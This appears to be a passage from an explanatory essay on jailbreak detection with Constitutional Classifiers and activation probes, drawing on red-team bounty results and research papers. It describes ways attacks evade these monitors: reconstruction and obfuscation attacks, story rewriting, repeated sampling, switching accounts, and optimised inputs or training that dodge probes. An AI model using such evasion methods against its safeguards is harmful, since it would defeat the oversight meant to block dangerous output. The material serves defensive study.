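The first Constitutional Classifiers were two separate language models, one that read the user's prompt and another that read Claude's answer. They learned from synthetic examples written to fit a "constitution", a list of rules about what Claude may help with. Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

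In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for detectors that need less compute because they reuse what the protected model has already computed. They trained these detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about making biological weapons. Some of the prompts used jailbreak templates, foreign languages, ciphers or prefilled answers. The detectors therefore learned from many disguises, whereas those of Zou and colleagues had learned only from plain harmful text.

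About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous biological questions in disguise, some using disguises that were absent from the detectors' training data. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had used the other 2,500 to draw harmful answers from a model. The table compares the detectors with separate text classifiers of various sizes, across false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. The compute figures are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret.

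| Detector | Cost, as a share of the main model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | Worse than a classifier 0.6% of the model's size |
| Probe using the peak of a moving average of token scores | 0.1% | Comparable to a classifier 2% of the model's size |
| Probe at the end of an added question about biological harm | 3% | About the same |
| Retrained copy of the model's last layer | 4.25% | Close to a classifier 25% of the model's size |

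The last row is some evidence that a large model's internal states help with unfamiliar attacks. The retrained layer did clearly worse than separate classifiers on data like its training data, but matched those same classifiers on the new test data. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think it generalised better because it builds on a larger model. But a larger model knows more about biology and ciphers as well as harm, so the advantage may not come from a representation of harm.

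They also warn that nobody had attacked these probes. The red-teamers had worked against Claude 3.5 models with other classifiers, while the probes read a Claude 3 model. Under direct attack, the probes might perform worse relative to separate classifiers, partly because they are built into the model under attack. Since the probes read only prompts, their results test premise 4 only at the prompt stage and don't show whether writing a harmful answer produces a signal.

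### Why the answer needs its prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the first generation of classifiers. A reconstruction attack scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless text and has the model assemble them, so the prompt classifier never reads the request in one piece. An obfuscation attack has the model answer in coded language, which the answer classifier can't decode without the prompt.

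Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then each new part of the answer in the context of everything before it. With a text classifier, the safeguards then needed 50% more compute, because a larger model had to read the answers. A probe doesn't have to read the prompt separately, because the activations it reads already depend on it.

These disguises also made the protected model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly without a disguise, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. A disguise complicated enough to confuse a detector may therefore also make the model's answer worse. However, the second attack reduced accuracy less than the first, and the researchers expect attackers to find disguises that reduce it less still.

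### Teaching a probe to ignore the harmless part

The probe in the new system is linear and reads the activations of all the model's layers at once. Let $z_t$ be its raw score at token $t$, before conversion to a probability. During training, the method averages the scores over the last $M = 16$ tokens, so that a single odd token can't decide the result:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

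Each position then gets a weight in the loss proportional to $e^{\bar z_t}$, much as in SingProbe, so a harmless introduction counts for little in a harmful exchange. Three made-up exchanges, with three positions each, show what the weights change:

| Exchange | Smoothed scores | Loss, equal weights | Loss, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful after a harmless introduction | −4, −4, 3 | 2.69 | 0.06 |
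| Harmless throughout | −4, −4, −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmless, with a false alarm at the end | −4, −4, 3 | 1.03 | 3.04 |

Equal weights heavily penalize the probe in the first exchange for correctly scoring the introduction as harmless. The new weights remove almost all of that penalty and make the penalty for a false alarm about three times as large. In use, a moving average, which is easier to compute as the answer grows, replaces the 16-token window.

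### The probe against text classifiers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers, one a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other about a third of its size. All three read whole exchanges and had thresholds at which they refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The test data were about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers whose work had not been used in training.

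The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the smaller text classifier and almost as few as the larger one. The researchers estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small text classifier takes 8 billion. Probes that read fewer layers let more attacks through, and so did probes trained without the smoothing or the weights.

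This is strong evidence that a linear probe can detect realistically disguised harm in exchanges with a low false-positive rate. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, a problem that would mostly not show up in everyday conversations. The test also counted an attack as stopped if the probe raised an alarm at any point in the answer, even after the harmful part. The researchers acknowledge that the attacks' true success rate may be higher.

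Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger text classifier worked much better than either alone, and better than combining the two text classifiers. The larger classifier's scores also agreed less with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's, so the probe and the larger classifier seem to make different mistakes. Anthropic takes this to mean that the probe picks up things a text classifier can't.

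This may have more ordinary explanations. The two text classifiers are both fine-tuned language models, while the probe is a linear formula on a different model, so its errors would probably differ from theirs whatever it had learned. The attacks may also have favoured the probe. Red-teamers in the earlier rounds were trying to get past text classifiers, so if the 7,000 exchanges came from those rounds, they contain the disguises that worked best on such classifiers.

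Fomin found a similar difference with open tools. LlamaGuard, a text classifier, caught 97.4% of harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, and flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, tested on datasets it hadn't trained on, caught 64.7% of harmful requests and 59.5% of jailbreaks, and flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts. The two had different training data, which may explain much of the contrast, but a service that ran both would catch more than one that ran either alone.

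### The probe as the first of two stages

In the final system, the probe reads every exchange while the model writes. If its score stays below a threshold, nothing further happens. If the score crosses it, a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system decides on a weighted sum:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe outputs 3 and the classifier outputs −4, their weighted sum is 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15, so a confident classifier can outweigh a fairly confident probe.

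From December 2025 to January 2026, the system ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. A probe that refused everything it flagged at this threshold would be unusable, but it works as a first stage because the rest of the system would have let through about 99% of the exchanges it escalated. The system cost about 40 times less to run than the exchange classifier that used one text model for everything.

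### What the red-teamers found

In each round, red-teamers received eight questions about such weapons and looked for a single strategy that would get the guarded model to answer them. The largest reward was between \$25,000 and \$35,000, depending on the round. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the guarded model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

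| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

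In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a strategy that made it answer all eight questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took them 30 hours. This is an impressive record for a safeguard that adds so little overhead.

The counts are too small to show that adding the probe made the system more robust. If each attempt on the final system were as likely to succeed as an attempt on the system with two text classifiers in stages, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the first system's rate, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The protected models, the rewards and half of the questions also changed between rounds.

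A universal jailbreak can exist even if nobody in a bounty programme finds one. Participants also found none for the system that used two text classifiers in stages and no probe, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

An attack on the final system had to overcome Claude's training to refuse as well as both detectors, and the results don't show how much each defence contributed. They still give some evidence about the probe, because the text classifier reads only what the probe escalates. Every harmful answer that the classifiers stopped must therefore have triggered the probe first. If attackers had found an easy way to avoid triggering it, the text classifier would not have stopped them.

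But the probe's score only had to reach a threshold that 5.5% of all traffic reaches. At that level, the probe could work by flagging nearly every exchange about dangerous chemistry or biology, with the text classifier then separating out the harmful ones. The probes that Schwarz tested on matched pairs behaved much like that. The record is therefore compatible with a probe that detects the subject rather than the harm.

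The count of vulnerabilities is also a poor test of the necessity argument's claim that a suitable detector could catch any harmful answer, because a strategy that got two full answers past the system would not have counted as high-risk. Even if no harmful answer had got past the system, that would show only that a readable signal accompanies such answers, since nobody removed the signal to find out whether Claude could write them without it.

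### Fable 5 and the cost of a wide margin

Anthropic has since extended its classifiers to more subjects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the classifiers on Fable 5, launched in June 2026, as separate AI systems that build on the earlier work. It doesn't mention a probe, so the classifiers' record is evidence about guarding a model in general rather than about probes in particular. More than 1,000 hours of attacks in a bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* adds that the programme's roughly 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks for specific, simpler tasks.

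Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported a bypass of the model's cybersecurity restrictions soon after launch. Anthropic disputed one such claim, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Amazon researchers also got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often.

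A detector that had learned a signal common to all attacks would not have needed retraining on this one. The example is ambiguous, though, because the classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic says the bypass fell within that margin.

In biology and chemistry, the margin was so wide at launch that most requests went to a less capable model. The classifiers therefore didn't have to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same subject, but people who work in those fields were often sent to the less capable model too. An update in August cut biology-related fallbacks to that model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

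### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google has also deployed probes on its Gemini models, and the research behind them describes more fully where probes fail. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the user's input. The researchers trained them on 3,175 examples, nearly all short, then tested them on very long prompts, multi-turn conversations, and jailbreaks.

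The table shows three of the probes and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself used as a text classifier. The second probe uses the moving average from the 2025 Anthropic study. The third learns how much weight to give each token and takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. The researchers selected this third probe for further tests.

| Result | Linear, plain average | Linear, moving average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
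|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attacks missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Existing jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Very long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
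| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

A plain average fails on long prompts because a short attack barely changes an average taken over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The moving average fixes this problem and catches more disguised attacks than the selected probe in two of the three relevant rows. However, it also flags three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. These results may understate how well linear probes can perform. On other datasets, the researchers' linear probe did much worse than an earlier study's logistic regression, probably because they had tuned their training for larger probes.

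The existing jailbreaks applied fixed changes in wording, such as added strings of text, to harmful requests from the test data. The selected probe missed 2.4% of these, compared with 8.6% of the plain attacks. It may have reacted to the jailbreak text itself, which would be useful for a filter but wouldn't show that the probe detects the underlying harm.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story, and another check confirmed that the answer was still harmful. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these stories, about five times its miss rate on plain attacks. If harmful content produces a readable signal as the model writes it, a probe on the answers should catch many of the stories that the input probe missed. Kramár and colleagues leave probes on answers to future work, so their results can't directly support or undermine the necessity argument.

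They conclude that their best probes perform about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and cost much less to run. The finding of similar performance depends on their overall score, which counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting makes sense for a public service where attacks are rare, but the selected probe still missed about twice as many of the stories and multi-turn attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

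As at Anthropic, combining a probe with a language model did best. Here the probe decides the clearly harmful and clearly harmless prompts and passes only the uncertain ones to the language model. Passing on 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either detector alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty. Even a combination that cost about a fiftieth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had a lower error. The researchers say none of this does much to stop attackers who adapt to the detector.

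## Natural and optimised jailbreaks: where the argument stops

Most of the jailbreaks described so far, including those in the probe tests by Zou and colleagues, are natural, meaning nobody chose them to defeat the detector under test. A detector that misses one harmful answer in 500 does well against natural jailbreaks, but it may do badly against someone who searches for the answer it misses. People therefore usually limit the necessity argument to natural jailbreaks.

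### Harmful states and flagged states

Let $H$ be the set of internal states that lead a model to harmful output, and $D$ the set of states that a particular detector flags. The harmful states it misses form the set $H \setminus D$. Against natural jailbreaks, the miss rate depends on how often each of these states arises:

$$m = \frac{\sum_{h \in H \setminus D} p(h)}{\sum_{h \in H} p(h)}$$

where $p(h)$ is the share of natural attempts that produce the state $h$. These frequencies don't bind a search. If $R$ is the set of states that some input can produce, a search can succeed whenever

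$$R \cap (H \setminus D) \neq \varnothing$$

Suppose that there are only four harmful states:

| Harmful state | Share of harmful answers from natural jailbreaks | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | Yes |
| 2 | 29.8% | Yes |
| 3 | 0.2% | No |
| 4 | 0% | No |

The miss rate is 0.2%, and all the misses come from state 3. Developers who find state 3 in testing can train the detector to flag it, which reduces the miss rate to zero. State 4 remains, and no test on natural jailbreaks will reveal it, because natural jailbreaks don't produce state 4.

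State 4 is a problem only if some input can produce it. Attacks that optimise input vectors directly can produce states that no typed message can, so chatbot users may be unable to trigger a gap that these attacks expose. A search may also run out of time before it finds a gap that exists.

False positives limit how far developers can enlarge $D$ to close such gaps.

### What repetition does to a low miss rate

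Even without a clever search, an attacker can simply keep trying. If attempts are independent and the detector misses each with probability $m$, the chance of at least one miss in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-m)^n$$

| Attempts | Miss rate 0.2% | Miss rate 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 18% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 18% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 86% |

These attempts would produce a harmful answer if there were no detector, and the attacker learns nothing from the failures. A detector that misses a tenth as many of them only forces this attacker to make ten times as many attempts.

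Repetition has a similar effect on refusals. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five chat models without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave a single answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% got at least one harmful answer. For OLMo-3-7B, the share of requests answered harmfully rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

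These results also show where the simple formula goes wrong. About a quarter of the requests never got a harmful answer from Llama in 10,000 tries, while others got one quickly, so the requests can't all have had the same failure rate. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own hidden success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. The share of requests that resist all $N$ attempts then shrinks roughly as

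$$c\,N^{-\alpha}$$

for constants $c$ and $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, ten times as many attempts still leaves about 40% of the previously resistant requests unbroken. Under the simple formula with a miss rate of 0.2%, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts leaves only about 17% of them. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

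The same reasoning applies to detectors. Uneven miss rates protect against blind repetition but help attackers who learn from their failures. Suppose a detector misses 2% of attempts on one request in ten and never misses on the others. The average miss rate is 0.2%. If every request had that rate, an attacker would have an 86% chance of at least one miss after 1,000 attempts. With the uneven rates, the chance is only 10% for a randomly chosen request. But an attacker who works out which requests or disguises belong to the weak tenth has an 87% chance after just 100 attempts.

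Developers can estimate the risk from blind repetition in advance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write the chance of at least one failure over queries with different failure probabilities $p_i$ as

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

Much of this risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. But the method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. An attacker who searches for failures changes the distribution, so the forecast and the measured miss rate no longer apply.

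These calculations leave out what happens after an alarm. With a miss rate of 0.2%, someone who makes 1,000 attempts on a live service sets off about 998 alarms. If the service closes the account at the tenth alarm, the attacker has only about a 2% chance of evading the detector before then. The attacker can open new accounts, but the attempts may still resemble one another. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), six red-teamers spent two months attacking a monitor that compares activity across sessions. They reused variants of their attacks even after switching user IDs, so the monitor could connect attempts that looked isolated. This protection doesn't work against attackers who have their own copies of the model and the detector, because they can search for a miss without anyone noticing.

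### A scale of attacks

Many kinds of attack fall between a natural jailbreak and an input optimised against a detector. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) distinguishes two features of an attack: whether the attacker uses fixed templates or refines each prompt in response to the model's replies, and whether the attacker consults a monitor, or a stand-in for it, when choosing which prompts to keep. Only the second makes an attack adaptive towards the monitor.

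| Type of attack | What guides the choice of input | Influence of the detector on that choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Nothing beyond the original choice of template | None |
| Human rewriting | A person's judgement and past successes | Some, if the person can see what gets blocked |
| Automated rewriting | Another language model's judgement | Usually none |
| Search against the model | Whether the model complies | None |
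| Search against the detector | Whether the model complies and the detector stays silent | Direct |

Red-teaming a guarded production system falls between human rewriting and a search against the detector, because red-teamers learn something about the detector from every blocked answer. Natural jailbreaks may also become more like the results of such a search over time. If people mostly share the ones that still work on a guarded service, those in circulation will increasingly be ones its detector misses, even if nobody ran a search.

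More optimisation doesn't always make an attack better at evading a probe. The Gemini probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed far more of the attacks rewritten as stories than of the existing jailbreaks, although the rewriting took only one try. The researchers had first built a more complicated attack that revised its prompts using feedback on whether they had succeeded, but they dropped it because it did not do significantly better than the one-try rewriting. It probably mattered more that the stories were so unlike the short, direct requests that made up most of the probe's training data.

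Searching for attacks against a model can still make it refuse far less often. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares the attack success rates of fixed templates with those of an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to jailbreak a particular model.

| Model | Fixed templates | Trained attacker | Trained attacker, after defensive training |
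|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 94% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-OSS-20B looks fairly safe if you test it only with templates. The last column is encouraging because the researchers trained a new attacker from scratch against each defended model. But it covers only one kind of attacker, and another might do better. The experiment also measured only whether the models complied, not whether a detector could read harm in their activations.

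### Optimised inputs can be conspicuous

Optimising a prompt against the model may even make the attack easier to detect. Some searches use the model's gradients to choose tokens one at a time, and early versions often produced strings that no person would write. In 2024, *Between the Bars* reported that such prompts were far outside the range of text the model normally handles, even compared with prompts of very similar meaning. Their activations differed enough that unsupervised methods, which use no labels, could separate the two groups.

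Later searches also aimed for fluent text, which defeats the simplest test for oddness, perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text on average. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) compared 1,012 harmful requests, each ending in text optimised by one of five search methods, with 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have similar perplexity to the fluent attacks. As intended, perplexity alone then separated the two sets about as well as chance, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51.

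Their own detector follows the model's uncertainty about the next token through the prompt. Let $Z_t$ be this uncertainty at token $t$, measured relative to its usual level in the system prompt. The detector keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

The detector keeps a running total that never falls below zero, so values of −0.5, 1, −1, 1, 1, 1 give totals of 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3. A lasting rise adds up until the total crosses a threshold, whereas later low values cancel a single spike. The detector's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.91 on six models. On Llama-2-7B, about 80% of the prompts that set off the detector did so inside the optimised text, and the other 20% were harmless.

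None of the attacks targeted this detector, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues warn that attackers could try to keep the uncertainty low. The detector also measures uncertainty, not harm, so it would let through plain harmful requests, which produce about the same uncertainty as ordinary text.

Fluent natural jailbreaks also evade detectors of unusual text. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records of such attempts at any of five thresholds, although 346 of the attempts succeeded. A detector of unusual text can therefore complement a harm detector by covering model states that arise mostly from optimisation searches. But its success against optimised inputs is not evidence that those inputs produce a readable representation of harm.

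### What successful evasion refutes

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) that inputs optimised against detectors of internal states can evade them while the model still produces harmful output. This refutes the claim that a fixed detector can read every harmful state. The attackers could reach states in $H \setminus D$, so premise 4 fails if it is supposed to hold for all attacks. An attack-independent representation, as Zou and colleagues describe it, would therefore not by itself guarantee an attack-independent detector.

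The finding says little about natural jailbreaks, which put no pressure on the detector. A probe can catch most of them and still have gaps that only a search would find. Nor does it show that the evading states are unreadable. There is a difference between these two claims:

- For every detector, some harmful input evades it.
- Some harmful input evades every detector.

Successful evasion supports the first claim, but only the second claim would count against premises 2 and 3. Since a complex enough decoder can always succeed, the question is whether one simple detector could recognise both the evading states and those produced by other attacks, without flagging much harmless text.

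Training a model against a probe provides some evidence that a new detector can read what an old one misses. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained two models that comply with harmful requests, with the aim of lowering a probe's harm score. When the probe was kept fixed, the models learned to evade it completely, but their answers still scored above 0.40 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Newly trained probes could still detect the harm. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* describes a similar experiment and explains that the activations had moved across the fixed probe's boundary but still encoded harm linearly.

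For example, suppose harmful answers score 4 on average, harmless ones score 0, and the probe flags anything above 2. If training lowers all scores by 3, the averages become 1 and −3. The old threshold now misses the average harmful answer, but a new threshold at −1 separates the two groups as well as before.

The researchers also tried updating the probe after every training step. Harmful output then fell substantially, and new linear probes still reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. So the models largely stopped giving harmful answers instead of hiding them from the probe, as one would expect if harmful answers are hard to write without a readable signal. But many of the new answers, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text, so the training may have damaged something else, as with circuit breakers.

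It is also unclear how far this applies to jailbreaks, because the experiment changed the models' weights, not their inputs. An attacker who can only choose inputs has less control over the activations. But the attacker needs only one input that works, whereas the training had to change the models' answers to harmful requests in general.
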